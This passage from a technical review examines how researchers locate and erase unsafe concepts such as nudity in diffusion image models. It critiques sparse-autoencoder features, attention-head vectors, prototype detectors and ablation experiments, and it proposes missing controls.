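The benefit of the projection is less certain. Without it, Shi and colleagues report 17 detections, a CLIP score of 30.87 and an FID of 16.64. These are exactly He and colleagues' results for 20 features, which came from block 9. If Shi and colleagues copied them, the comparison mixes the effect of the projection with the effect of the layer. Their own FID of 1.15 is far lower than 16.64, but the two may not be comparable. They describe FID as the shift from the original model's pictures, while the figures for the other methods match those in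 He and colleagues' table and may use a different reference.

**Concept Acupuncturist** uses public SAEs for SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. It scores features much as SAeUron does, picks the block with the highest-scoring feature, and keeps every feature in that block with at least a fifth of the top score. It then multiplies these features by negative numbers, records the block's altered output, and fine-tunes the block to reproduce that output, so the finished model no longer needs the SAE.

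Only two features guide the erasure of nudity, but the fine-tuned block contains 13.6 percent of the U-Net's parameters, compared with the 0.25 percent that ConceptPrune changes. The erasure also sometimes removed the whole person from the picture. *Concept Acupuncturist* attributes this partly to strong suppression and notes that people remained intact for other prompts. The two features could also overlap with those for a human body, which would help explain the removal.

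### What the dictionary contains

An SAE has only the features it learned from its training data. Cywiński and Deja tested this by training an SAE on 25 of the 50 styles. When they erased a style from those 25, the classifier failed to recognise it in 99.8 percent of pictures. When they erased one of the other 25, the classifier failed in 51.0 percent, and recognition of the styles that should have remained fell to 67.4 percent. An SAE trained on ordinary pictures may therefore have no good feature for a rare kind of violence.

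For Stable Diffusion 1.4, *Concept Acupuncturist* used the SAEs from SAeUron, which were trained on UnlearnCanvas prompts. Erasing parachutes required a multiplier of −120, compared with −5 on SDXL-Turbo. The SAEs may have represented parachutes poorly because parachutes are not among the 20 objects in UnlearnCanvas, but the change of model could also have contributed to the difference.

SNCE, by contrast, may have done better in its tests than it would on unfamiliar prompts. He and colleagues trained its SAE on 30,000 prompts from I2P and a collection of user prompts with high scores for unsafe content, then tested SNCE on I2P.

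Dictionary size also matters. A small dictionary forces several kinds of content into one feature, while a large one may split a concept into finer features. None of the four papers systematically tests the effect of dictionary size for unsafe content. Even with 20,480 features, the SAEs in SAeUron left 18 to 20 percent of the activations' variance unexplained. SAeUron adds this remainder back unchanged, so the intervention does not affect any part of the concept it contains.

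### Split and shared concepts

A feature may not match a concept that people would name. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, suppressing one feature removed nudity from example pictures, but suppressing any single one of the top five church features left the church in place. The paper suggests that a church consists of several visual parts, such as spires and walls. When Cywiński and Deja had GPT-4o describe their features for rabbits, it mentioned faces, eyes and ears rather than whole rabbits. *SAEmnesia* (2025) points out that such splitting also makes erasure take more computation, because the search has to cover several features.

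Conversely, several concepts may share a feature. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* that the training loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few features but does nothing to keep concepts separate. For example, an invented activation (5, 4) equals 5 times "horse" plus 2 times "grass", but also 5 times "grass" plus 4 times "fence". Both combinations use two features and have no error, so the loss does not favour the correct one.

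In Kim and colleagues' examples, using SAeUron to remove dogs in a cartoon style also degraded flowers in that style. SAEs were supposed to prevent this side effect of editing neurons, but here editing features caused it too.

Both papers propose training the SAE with concept labels. *SAEmnesia* ties each concept to one feature. Kim and colleagues add a loss that makes feature patterns more similar within a concept and less similar between concepts, and they give the encoder an extra nonlinear layer. Training with labels may well improve erasure, but it weakens the SAE as evidence about the model. A feature that was trained to match "dog" does not show that the model itself represents dogs separately from other concepts, and the same is true of a trained probe.

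### Features of the text and features of the image

Like a neuron in a U-Net's value projections, a feature in the text encoder can only reflect the prompt. He et al. use several words and phrases for each concept, which makes a feature less likely to respond to just one spelling, but every pair still names the concept explicitly. *SAEmnesia* also argues that working only on the text encoder can be less effective, especially against adversarial prompts that exploit later parts of the model.

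U-Net features can better reflect what appears in the image than text-encoder features can. In SAeUron's heat maps, the butterfly features were active on the butterfly regardless of the surrounding style. Text-encoder features have no position in the image, so researchers can't check them this way. However, U-Net features can still carry traces of the prompt, as can the image tokens that Yang and colleagues scored.

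### Detecting a concept and removing it

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) distinguished using SAE features to detect a concept from using them to alter it. When they used SAeUron to remove horses, weak multipliers left the horse partly visible, while strong ones caused severe visual errors. They also found that a typical multiplier made the activations more spread out than normal. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training, which can damage the image even if the feature represents only horses.

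Their alternative uses the features only to find the horse. It marks each image position where a horse feature is above its average, then replaces the whole activation there with one from a random unmarked position in the same image. The method averaged up to 95.33 percent on the UnlearnCanvas measures, which Cassano and colleagues report as 3.82 percent above the best earlier SAE method for objects. It also needs no multiplier, so users don't have to tune a strength for each concept.

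The result is good evidence that the features locate objects in the image, but it does not show that they produce those objects, because the replacement removes everything at the marked positions, including whatever the SAE failed to capture. The replacement also works better for objects than for nudity. Replacing a horse with grass leaves a sensible picture, but covering a naked person requires clothes, which the rest of the picture may not contain.

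## Nearest-neighbour tests: concept, word or prompt template

In a nearest-neighbour test, the researcher stores labelled vectors, finds the one most similar to a new vector, and checks whether the two have the same label. If they nearly always do, the vectors contain information that separates the labels. The test measures only detection, and a component can help to detect a concept without helping to draw it.

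Zhang and colleagues ran nearest-neighbour tests on attention head vectors (AHVs), which record how strongly image tokens attend to one word in each of the 1,368 heads of FLUX.1-dev. Two AHVs may be similar because their prompts describe the same thing, contain the same word or share a template, and a high similarity score alone doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### One hundred object classes

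The test has five steps:

1. Take the same 1,500 prompts as for the ranking of heads by sensitivity, 15 by Gemini for each of 100 ImageNet object classes.
2. Run the model on every prompt and compute the AHV of the object's name, averaged over the denoising steps.
3. Store two thirds of the vectors (1,000) with their class labels and keep the other 500 for testing.
4. Find the stored vector closest to each test vector, and count a success if both belong to the same class.
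5. Repeat with other splits and average the results.

The average accuracy was 98.73 ± 0.77 percent, so about six of the 500 test vectors had a nearest neighbour from another class. Guessing would succeed about 1 percent of the time, since each class supplies about 1 percent of the stored vectors.

Zhang and colleagues describe a 2:1 split with five-fold cross-validation, but five folds normally give a 4:1 split, so they probably averaged over five random splits. An appendix gives the full vector's accuracy as 99.6 percent and doesn't explain why this differs from the other reported figure, though errors are rare by either figure.

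It would help to know which classes the few errors involve. Mistaking a teapot for a coffee pot would suggest that the vectors reflect meaning or appearance, while mistaking it for a bus in the same sentence frame would suggest that they reflect the prompt template.

### An example with three heads

This example uses two concepts, "dog" and "teapot", and two templates, "a photo of a ..." and "a drawing of a ...". The table gives invented sensitivities for two models with three heads each.

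| Prompt | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| photo of a dog | (0.30, 0.05, 0.10) | (0.20, 0.15, 0.05) |
| drawing of a dog | (0.28, 0.06, 0.16) | (0.20, 0.15, 0.30) |
| photo of a teapot | (0.08, 0.25, 0.10) | (0.16, 0.19, 0.05) |
| drawing of a teapot | (0.07, 0.24, 0.17) | (0.16, 0.19, 0.30) |

The drawing of a dog is the test vector and the other three vectors are in the store. In model 1, its distance to the photo of a dog is √(0.02² + 0.01² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.064. The drawing of a teapot is 0.277 away and the photo of a teapot is 0.282 away, so the nearest neighbour is the photo of a dog, which shares the test vector's concept.

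In model 2, the third head responds strongly to the word "drawing" or to something that goes with it. The photo of a dog is now 0.250 away and the drawing of a teapot only 0.057, so the nearest neighbour shares the template and the test counts an error. The first two heads still distinguish dogs from teapots, but the third head outweighs them.

### Whether the classes shared their templates

The example has only one vector for each combination of concept and template. A vector's correct match therefore has to come from the other template, and similarity due to a shared template can only cause errors.

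The same would be true of the real test if all 100 classes used the same 15 templates. A typical test vector would then share its template with about 66 stored vectors from other classes, but its class with only nine or ten stored vectors, all from other templates. An accuracy of 98.73 percent would mean that the object's name affects the AHV much more than the sentence around it does. The shared random seed would make this result more impressive, because pictures that start from the same noise and follow the same template probably have similar layouts.

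The result would be weaker if Gemini wrote separate templates for each class. It might, for example, have placed most teapots in kitchens and most dogs in gardens. Two teapot prompts would then often share a setting as well as a noun, and the setting could produce the match.

It is unclear from the paper which design was used. The main text describes 15 "diverse prompt templates for each class", which could mean one list shared by all classes or a separate list for each. The appendix prints several templates with a blank for the object's name, such as "a photo of a ..." and "a single ... centered in the frame", which suggests a shared list. But the appendix also mentions natural habitats, which suit a dog better than a teapot and so suggest separate lists. Publishing the 1,500 prompts would answer the question.

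### Holding out whole templates

A random split can overstate how well matching works on new wording, because the store may contain a near copy of the test prompt. Suppose every prompt in the example is run with two random seeds. The store for model 2 may then contain a second drawing of a dog, perhaps 0.01 away from the first. The test vector matches it, and the score is perfect even though the template dominates the vectors.

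If the researcher instead holds out the drawing template by moving all the drawings to the test set, the store contains only photos. The drawing of a dog is 0.250 from the photo of a dog and 0.256 from the photo of a teapot. The match is still correct, but the margin is so small that slightly different noise could reverse it. The random split did not reveal this weakness.

Zhang and colleagues used one seed per prompt, so their store contained no exact copies, but close paraphrases can have a similar effect. Their templates include both "a photo of a ..." and the same phrase followed by "interacting with the environment". A careful test would hold out such related templates together.

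When classes share templates, holding out a template also removes rivals with the same template but a different class, such as the drawing of a teapot. This makes the test easier, because a vector can no longer be matched to one of those rivals by mistake. The most demanding version, which Model 2 would fail, keeps those rivals in the store and removes only vectors of the same class with similar frames.

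### Accuracy by step and by block

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test with AHVs from single denoising steps. Accuracy was close to 100 percent at the first step and fell to around 94 percent at the last. They suggest that the model depends heavily on the text at the start and later concentrates on visual detail.

This pattern makes it more likely that the vectors identify words. At the first step the latent is pure noise, identical for every prompt, so the differences between AHVs must come from the text. The later blocks may already contain a rough prediction of the object at this step, so the vectors could reflect more than the word. But if they mainly reflected the object's appearance, accuracy should rise as the object takes shape.

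The test was also run on only the 24 numbers from one transformer block. The best block reached 90.2 percent, while several fell below 60 percent. Even 50 percent would be 50 times the rate of guessing, so information about the object's name seems to be spread widely across the network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the blocks complement each other, which is a good reason to use the full vector in a detector. The 98.73 percent result is for all the heads together, so it doesn't identify which heads are responsible for a concept.

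A useful baseline would be to run the same test on the text encoder's vectors, before any attention head has processed them. If those vectors identified the class just as well, the difference in the AHVs might simply come from the text encoder. Zhang and colleagues do not report this baseline.

### Comparing nudity vectors with prototypes

Zhang and colleagues computed one nudity AHV from each of 100 sexual prompts, which they took from earlier research on prompts that get past safeguards. They averaged these 100 vectors into a nudity prototype. They also averaged the 15 vectors of each of the 100 object classes into a prototype for that class.

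They then measured the cosine similarity of each nudity vector with all of these prototypes. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(v, p) = v · p / (‖v‖ ‖p‖)

The nudity vectors were more similar to the nudity prototype than to the object prototypes, with a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. This shows that the averages differ, but the two groups of similarities could still overlap a lot. There are 100 similarities with the nudity prototype and 10,000 with the object prototypes. If these were independent and normally distributed, averages only 1.2 standard deviations apart would give a p-value this small, and a threshold halfway between them would misclassify 27 percent of each group.

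The size of the difference in cosine can also mislead. AHVs contain no negative numbers, so a few heads that respond strongly to most words can make all the vectors look alike. For example, if "nude" has the vector (0.50, 0.30, 0.08) and "teapot" has (0.50, 0.30, 0.01), their cosine similarity is 0.993, even though the third head is eight times as sensitive to "nude" as to "teapot". A high similarity may therefore mean little, and a small difference may still be useful if it is consistent.

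The safeguard itself depends on a stricter comparison. With a single unsafe prototype, its basic risk score for a token is

risk(v) = cos(v, nudity prototype) − highest cos(v, object prototype)

A positive score means the vector is closer to nudity than to any of the 100 objects. If a vector has a similarity of 0.90 with the nudity prototype and 0.70 with the average object, but 0.92 with one object, its risk score is −0.02 and the detector misses it. Pooling all 10,000 similarities hides such cases. Zhang and colleagues do not report the share of the 100 nudity vectors with a positive score, which would be the most informative figure.

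### Vectors that helped to form their own prototype

Zhang and colleagues compared each nudity vector with a prototype that included that vector in its average, whereas no nudity vector contributed to an object prototype. This favours the nudity prototype, but probably only slightly. If the 100 nudity vectors were of equal length and perpendicular to each other, including each one in the average would give it a similarity of only 1/√100 = 0.1 with that average. Real AHVs have a lot in common, so the contribution of any one vector should matter much less.

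Leaving each vector out of the average before comparing it with the prototype would remove the problem. This correction would matter more for a smaller set, since the corresponding figure for ten perpendicular vectors is 0.32. The safeguard's sexual prototype comes from ten prompts, so a test on those same ten would be noticeably biased.

The prototypes also average different numbers of vectors. Averaging 100 cancels more of the variation between prompts than averaging 15, so the nudity prototype is probably less noisy. Building the nudity prototype from 15 prompts and testing on other nudity prompts would correct both imbalances.

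### Prompts from different sources

The more serious problem is that the nudity prompts and the object prompts differ in much more than nudity. The object prompts are short sentences that Gemini wrote, each meant to show one thing clearly. The nudity prompts come from research on attacks, and may be longer and contain several related words. If those words compete for attention, the AHV of each will change. A vector could therefore match the nudity prototype because it comes from the same kind of prompt.

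The prompts also differ in grammar and subject. "Nude" is an adjective, while the object classes are nouns, and different heads may process the two. Sexual prompts nearly always involve a person, while ImageNet consists mostly of animals and objects. The comparison would probably give much the same result if the heads distinguished adjectives from nouns, or people from objects, and had no particular response to nudity.

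As with SafeRoPE, careful design of the unsafe prompts would not solve this unless the safe prompts had the same templates.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to a matched comparison in their experiment on artists' styles, although they designed it to test the safeguard. They used 20 prompts for each of five artists, all from one dataset. To suppress one artist, they treated that artist's prototype as unsafe and added the other four to the safe prototypes. The CLIP score fell from 26.50 to 23.08 for the suppressed style, but only to 26.01 for the others. The safeguard can therefore distinguish between artists even when the prompts come from the same source. However, they built the prototypes from the same prompts they used in the test, and every prompt named its artist.

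### One word for each class

In the object test, all 15 prompts for a class use the same name. An AHV measures attention to that name, so the test may show only that the heads respond consistently to a word. A made-up word such as "blicket", used in the same 15 templates, could probably form its own cluster. If it did, a cluster would not be evidence that the model represents the word's meaning.

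A detector could also respond to the word's form. The text encoder splits some names into several tokens, which share the attention that a single token would receive. The detector could learn to recognise this pattern without any information about the object.

The sexual prompts may be more varied in this respect, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many distinct keywords the 100 comparison prompts contain, or whether the vectors of one keyword match those of another. In one example, the safeguard gave high risk scores to "body" and "skin", which suggests that it can respond to words other than "nude". However, both words are also common in harmless prompts about medicine and cosmetics.

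### What a t-SNE plot adds

Zhang and colleagues also plot the 1,500 object vectors with t-SNE, which arranges long vectors on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. The classes appear as compact, separate clusters. A t-SNE plot is a convenient way to look for mistakes, such as a class that splits into two groups.

The plot, however, adds little evidence about the concept beyond the nearest-neighbour score. It uses the same vectors, with the same words and templates, so any confound in the data affects both. The plotting method also does not preserve distances between clusters well, so a wide gap on the plot may not correspond to a large difference in the AHVs. The nearest-neighbour score at least gives an error rate on vectors whose labels the classifier did not have.

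Park and colleagues also used a t-SNE plot to show that head relevance vectors (HRVs), which count how often each head matched a concept best, cluster by concept across the denoising steps. But the vectors for all steps come from the same 2,100 pictures, so some clustering is likely even if the vectors would vary more across new pictures or concept words.

### Ambiguous words

An ambiguous word helps to separate word from concept, because its spelling stays the same while its sense changes. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (2024) gives the example of "rock" in language models. The nearest neighbours of its token embedding, the vector that the model uses before it processes the context, include both geological and musical terms, so they reveal the word but not the intended sense. Self-attention layers can then use the context to change the vector.

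Context does not always determine the sense of an ambiguous word in image models. White and Cotterell (2022) found in *Schrödinger's Bat* that CLIP encodes such a word as a mixture of its meanings. When they gave Stable Diffusion the sum of the encodings of two different words, it could draw both things in one picture. Editing the encoding of an ambiguous word changed which sense appeared. A head that receives a mixed encoding may respond to both senses at once. FLUX.1 takes its token encodings from T5 instead of CLIP, so the problem may be smaller there.

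In their experiment with ambiguous words, Park and colleagues used the heads to select the right sense. For "lavender", with Color as the desired concept and Plants as the undesired one, the multiplier for the word's attention map in head h was

r(h) = 2 · HRV_Color(h) − HRV_Plants(h)

Suppose one head has an entry of 1.8 for Color and 0.4 for Plants. Its multiplier is 3.2, so "lavender" has a stronger effect through that head. Another head, with 0.5 for Color and 2.0 for Plants, gets a multiplier of −1.0, which reverses the word's contribution. The entries of every HRV average 1, so the multipliers also average 1, and the method redistributes the word's influence between heads.

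Misreadings over the ten prompts fell from 63.0 to 15.9 percent, according to raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The raters looked at five pictures at a time and counted those that showed only the intended sense. Each of the 36 valid responses covered 60 pictures, which gives about 11 ratings per picture.

Because the word itself stayed the same, this is better evidence of meaning than a nearest-neighbour score on fixed class names.

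The evidence covers a narrow range of meanings, though. Seven of the ten prompts use the name of a plant or fruit as a colour, including "olive", "plum" and "apricot", so the result may mostly reflect a difference between colour heads and plant heads. The method also partly failed on the prompt about a rusted nut, where the change removed the food but did not produce the metal part.

Using only the desired concept's HRV fixed some prompts but failed on others, which suggests that suppressing the undesired sense matters. A useful further control would assign the same multipliers to random heads. If that also reduced misreadings, some of the effect would come from disturbing attention to the word rather than from choosing the right heads.

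The experiment also does not show that the heads respond differently to the two senses of "lavender" before the intervention. A researcher could test this by collecting AHVs for the word in sentences about colours and in sentences about plants, using the same frames. If the colour vectors matched those of "purple" and the plant vectors matched those of "rosemary", the AHVs would reflect sense as well as spelling.

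### Comparing image patches instead of words

The Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR), from *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares parts of the image with stored examples of unsafe content and doesn't use the word's column. (SafeRoPE is from a different paper, whose author list also begins with Yang and Li.) UVR works on FLUX.1-dev and on FLUX.1-kontext, a version that edits an existing picture.

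UVR first generates a few unsafe pictures. Grounded-SAM, a tool that outlines regions matching a description, marks the unclothed body parts. At those positions, UVR saves the output of an attention layer in the middle of the network at the final denoising step. The saved vectors are called anchors. Two pictures supplied 29 of them.

During a new run, UVR takes the output x of the same layer at each image position and computes

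s(x) = (1/N) · Σ (x · oₙ) / √D

where o₁ to o_N are the anchors and D is the length of each vector. If s(x) reaches a threshold, UVR treats the position as unsafe. The threshold is 0.6 for nudity and 0.3 for weapons.

Averaging the products gives the same result as comparing x once with the average anchor. UVR is therefore a prototype comparison, like the one for nudity AHVs, not a search for the nearest example. This may help explain why more anchors made little difference. With two source pictures, 9.3 percent of the outputs remained harmful, and with eight, 8.9 percent did.

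As written, the formula does not correct for vector length. With an average anchor of (1, 0), the vector (2, 2) scores twice as high as (1, 0), even though (1, 0) points in the same direction as the anchor. The comparison also has no safe anchors, so UVR would flag any patch that scored above the threshold, even if it resembled a harmless example more closely. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, reject a token that is closer to a harmless object than to nudity.

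Yang and colleagues compared UVR with a detector that uses attention to text tokens. They measured false positives on 1,000 COCO captions. The figures are accuracy, followed by the false positive rate, in percent:

| Concept | Text attention | Patches in new pictures | Patches in edited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 93 / 5 | 98 / 6 | 98 / 7 |
| Pikachu | 97 / 1 | 99 / 4 | 99 / 2 |
| Weapons | 88 / 18 | 88 / 18 | 91 / 9 |
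| Blood | 99 / 0 | 99 / 1 | 96 / 1 |

For nudity, comparing patches raised accuracy by five points but slightly increased false alarms. The results for edited pictures are the most relevant here, because the unsafe content can come from the reference picture without being mentioned in the editing instruction. A detector that only recognised the word "nude" would miss such cases, so the patches probably contain information about the body itself.

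The early steps in text-to-image generation are harder to interpret. With anchors for Van Gogh's style, the highest patch score at the first step was 0.49 for pictures in that style and 0.22 for unrelated COCO pictures. The latent is still pure noise at that step, so the difference must come from the prompt, which has already affected the image tokens through several blocks. The vector for an image patch can therefore contain traces of a word in the prompt.

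UVR then weakens the attention from flagged patches to text or to a reference picture. For new pictures, it also adds noise to those patches early in generation. On 854 sexual prompts from I2P, the number of unsafe pictures fell from 207 to 40. This shows that the comparison is useful in a safeguard, but the reduction also depends on how strongly UVR alters the flagged patches.

The false positive rates come from COCO, which mostly shows everyday scenes, so the 6 percent rate for nudity does not measure how often UVR would flag a swimmer or a marble statue. Yang and colleagues recommend additional moderation for medical, educational, artistic and journalistic images, where the right decision depends on context.

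### Controls that would separate the explanations

Five controls would show more clearly what a nudity vector represents. All five can use the same store of AHVs, as long as the test prompts are separate from the stored prompts.

| Control | Comparison | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Matched frame | the same sentence with "nude" and with "clothed" | prompt style, adjectives in general, the presence of a person |
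| Synonyms | store vectors for one word and test another with the same meaning | recognition of one particular word |
| Other languages | store English words and test translations | dependence on English spelling |
| Harmless sense | "nude" as a shade of lipstick | any response to the word regardless of its meaning |
| Harmless near neighbours | medical illustrations and classical art | a general response to skin or bodies |

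Zhang and colleagues report none of these five. To select features for SNCE, He and colleagues used matched sentences about naked and ordinary women, which is different from testing whether new vectors have the right nearest neighbour. The experiment with ambiguous words covers the harmless-sense control for ordinary concepts but not for unsafe ones. UVR's false positives on COCO are a partial substitute for the near-neighbour control, though COCO is probably an easy test.

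The controls are most informative in combination. With matched frames alone, the heads could still be responding to the word "nude", and with synonyms alone, to the style of sexual prompts. If the vector for one synonym were nearest to the vectors for another in a new frame, while the vector for "nude" lipstick were nearest to those for other cosmetics, neither the word nor the frame could easily explain both results.

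If a translated word does not match its English equivalent, the text encoder may not know the word. The researcher should first check that the model draws the right thing for each translation. The word "clothed" might also attract attention because it is unusual in a caption, so the matched frames should include other adjectives such as "tall" and "tired".

Testing near neighbours also requires deciding whether the label means nudity or unsafe content, since a classical statue may be nude without being unsafe. If the statue's vectors match the nudity prototype, they may correctly reflect nudity, but a detector that relies on them will block the statue. Vectors that separate statues from sexual images are closer to what a safety policy needs, provided that the separation doesn't come from the word "statue".

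These tests would take little compute. Five controls, with 100 prompts each and ten random seeds per prompt, would require 5,000 pictures. Zhang and colleagues measured 8.2 seconds per picture on one GPU with their safeguard running, including the time to compute the AHVs. At that speed, all five controls would take about eleven and a half hours.

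## Ablation: does the concept depend on the selected components?

A head can respond to "nude" in every prompt without affecting the image, so researchers also test heads by ablation. These tests need a control, because a large enough disturbance anywhere in the network will change the image.

### Weakening heads in order

Park and colleagues tested their head relevance vectors (HRVs) this way. For a concept such as Material, they rank the 128 cross-attention heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by their entries in the HRV. They weaken the most relevant head first, then add the second, and so on through all 128. A second series starts with the least relevant head. To weaken a head, they multiply its attention map by −2 at every denoising step, but only in the columns for words, not in those for the start marker, end marker or padding.

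If the ranking is good, the concept should disappear early when the most relevant heads are weakened first, and late when they are weakened last. In one example, a copper object no longer looked like copper once the 11 most relevant heads had been weakened. In the reverse order, the copper remained visible until 71 heads had been weakened.

Beyond the copper example, Park and colleagues measured the effect on larger sets of pictures for nine concepts. At each point in a series, they used CLIP to score how well 30 to 150 pictures matched the concept word. They used three random seeds per prompt, so the Material prompts, which combine five objects with ten materials, gave 150 pictures, and the Animals prompts, which name ten animals, gave 30. The scores fell faster when the most relevant heads came first.

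For five of the nine concepts, including Material, none of the test words were used to build the HRV. The ranking therefore generalizes to new words of the same kind, such as "copper".

### The random orders

Park and colleagues also weakened the heads in three random orders. They measured the area between the CLIP score curves for each order and its reverse. Starting from either end of a random order should have the same effect on average, so the average area should be close to zero.

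| Concept | HRV order | Three random orders |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric Patterns | 14.75 | 4.29, 0.14, −3.61 |
| Furniture | 14.42 | −5.48, 8.38, 2.99 |
| Image Style | 9.46 | −1.81, −1.89, 2.20 |
| Animals | 8.13 | 3.02, 0.19, −2.91 |
| Color | 7.33 | −1.83, −3.39, 5.33 |
| Material | 6.63 | −1.94, 5.85, 1.68 |
| Average | 10.12 | −0.63, 1.55, 0.95 |

The HRV order had the larger area in all 18 comparisons, which is good evidence that the ranking contains information about the concepts. But the margin varies. Material, the concept in the copper example, has the weakest result, and one random order came close to it. Three random orders are too few to show how often chance would produce an area of 6.63.

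A random order also doesn't control for heads that influence everything. If a few heads matter for all content, any ranking that puts them first will beat a random order. A better control would use the ranking for a different concept, for example by weakening heads in the order for Animals while the model draws copper bowls. If the copper disappeared just as early, the ranking would mostly reflect general influence.

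It would also help to score the bowl separately, because the CLIP score for "copper" falls both when the bowl turns to clay and when the whole picture breaks down.

### Why minus two is more than removal

Suppose a head's attention weights at one image position are 0.5 for the start marker, 0.3 for "copper" and 0.2 for "bowl". Multiplying the weight of "copper" by zero removes its contribution. Multiplying it by −2 changes it to −0.6, so the head now pushes the picture away from copper. The weight changes by 0.9, three times as much as it would with removal.

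The same happens to "bowl", whose weight becomes −0.4. The three weights now add up to −0.5 instead of 1, and later layers receive input unlike any they received in training.

The negative factor also lets a few heads cancel the contributions of others. Suppose ten heads each add one unit of copper, and the bowl looks like copper as long as the total is at least five. Removing three heads leaves seven units, so the bowl still looks like copper. Multiplying those three by −2 instead gives 7 − 6 = 1, and the copper disappears even though it did not depend on them.

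The copper example therefore shows that reversing these 11 heads overrides the other heads, while reversing far more low-ranked heads does not. It doesn't show that copper depends on the 11 heads. The comparison between the two orders is still fair in that both use the same factor.

Park and colleagues chose the factor from the range of −2 to 2 that Hertz and colleagues used for editing pictures. They tried other factors on two prompts, for an orange rose and for grapes. Weakening worked well with factors below zero and became stronger as the factor fell. If the effect needs a negative factor, the model may have enough other sources of the concept to still produce it when the selected components are simply removed. Repeating the area comparison with a factor of zero would test this.

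### Suppressing one word in the most sensitive heads

Zhang and colleagues used a cleaner intervention in FLUX.1-dev. They ranked all 1,368 heads by their sensitivity to "nude" and, in some of those heads, zeroed the attention from image tokens to that word. The other words kept their attention weights, so the intervention is much narrower than weakening every word.

When Zhang and colleagues suppressed the word in the most sensitive 5 percent of heads, about 68, the nudity disappeared from the example picture. When they suppressed it in the least sensitive 99 percent, about 1,354 heads, the picture remained unsafe. They conclude that a tiny subset of heads controls nudity. Their evidence is one row of example pictures for each order of suppression, most sensitive first and least sensitive first, and they don't count how often the result holds across prompts or random seeds.

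About 54 heads are in both the top 5 percent and the bottom 99 percent, so both tests suppressed them. In the second test, only about 14 heads could attend to "nude", and the picture was still unsafe.

The nudity in the first test's example probably depended on the 14 heads. Information about the word can also bypass these heads through the vectors of other words or through the CLIP vector for the whole prompt. But the nudity disappeared in that test even though those routes were open, so they were not enough to produce it on their own.

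Zhang and colleagues did count pictures when they tested their safeguard, which suppresses attention differently. It subtracts from the scores of risky tokens before the softmax, which shifts attention weight to other tokens. On 100 explicitly sexual prompts, the risk rate fell to 45.9 percent, compared with 61.3 percent for the best competing method. The safeguard first has to detect the risky words, and its failures may come from that step. Still, one picture without nudity is weak evidence of how often suppressing attention will work.

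### A control matched for attention removed

In Zhang and colleagues' test with 1,500 object prompts, the top 5 percent of heads accounted for 78.2 percent of the total sensitivity. If the share for "nude" is similar, suppressing the top heads removes most of the model's strongest attention to the word. The nudity might then disappear because so little of that attention is left, regardless of which heads supplied it.

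Removing the bottom 99 percent does not settle this, because we don't know how much of the sensitivity it holds. The top 1 percent must hold at least a fifth of the top 5 percent's share, which is 15.6 percent of the total sensitivity, and at most all of that share. The second test therefore removed between 21.8 and 84.4 percent of the sensitivity. The survival of the nudity would be strong evidence that certain heads are special only if this test removed more than the first, and it may have removed far less.

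A fair control would remove the same amount of attention from different heads. The other 95 percent of heads hold only 21.8 percent of the sensitivity, so the test has to weaken the top heads partially:

1. In one run, set the attention to "nude" to zero in the bottom 95 percent of heads, which removes 21.8 percent of the total.
2. In another run from the same noise, multiply the attention to "nude" by 0.72 in the top 5 percent. This removes 28 percent of their 78.2 percent, which is also about 21.8.
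3. Repeat both runs over many prompts and seeds, and count how often the nudity disappears.

If the nudity disappears more often in the second run, the top heads have more influence per unit of attention. If it disappears equally often in both runs, only the amount of attention removed matters. If neither run removes the nudity, the researcher would have to split the top heads into groups and remove larger, equal amounts of attention from each group.

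Sensitivity is only an approximate basis for matching, because it averages the highest 5 percent of image tokens and ignores the rest. Summing the word's whole column would be more accurate. Matching the length of the removed vectors would be better still, because it also accounts for the values.

Even a matched test would not show whether these heads handle important words in general or "nude" in particular. The researcher could check this by suppressing "nude" in the 68 heads most sensitive to "teapot" and seeing whether the nudity still disappears.

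### SafeRoPE's groups of heads

Yang and colleagues apply random rotations to the heads they selected for SafeRoPE and to other groups of heads. They show the resulting images but report no counts. They conclude that disturbing all heads degrades image quality, so a safeguard should alter only the selected ones.

This is mainly evidence about side effects. Disturbing more than a thousand heads could damage a picture even if every head had the same function. The selected heads should be compared with random groups of the same size, under rotations of the same strength.

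Yang and colleagues do give counts for a comparison of random and learned rotations. On Unsafe-1K, random rotations reduced the share of explicit pictures only from 38.8 to 35.2 percent, while learned rotations reduced it to 15.4 percent. Most of the reduction therefore comes from training the rotations. Measuring how much the choice of heads adds would require learning rotations for randomly chosen heads too, and Yang and colleagues do not report that test.

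Yang and colleagues also disturbed the model without selecting any heads. FLUX.1 gives every text token the same position, zero. When they replaced these positions with random ones, nudity, violence and some artistic styles disappeared from example pictures. Most harmless prompts still worked, though those asking for long written text worked less well. Yang and colleagues suggest that unsafe prompts tend to be complex and, unlike simple prompts, rely on several tokens acting together.

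Nudity may thus be easier to disrupt than a dog or a teapot, no matter which components are disturbed, so any test of unsafe heads should include harmless prompts about as complex as the unsafe ones.

### Causal tracing

Researchers searched whole layers of these models before they turned to single heads. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied causal tracing, a method from research on language models that restores activations instead of removing them, as ablation does. The researcher adds noise to the prompt's vectors so that the model loses an attribute, such as a style, then copies one layer's activations from an undisturbed run into the noisy one. If the attribute returns, that layer is called a "causal state".

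Basu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's knowledge of visual attributes is spread across the U-Net, but that the text encoder has only one causal state. In language models, by contrast, facts had been found concentrated in a few neighbouring layers. Basu and colleagues edited concepts through that one state in the text encoder, because targeted changes to the U-Net would affect other content.

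A follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), found that these results depend on the model. Knowledge was also spread over the U-Nets of other models, to varying degrees, but DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strong causal states. The single causal state in the text encoder was absent from SDXL and DeepFloyd, and the paper concludes that it appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder by itself. FLUX.1 combines CLIP with T5, so by that reasoning it would not have this state either.

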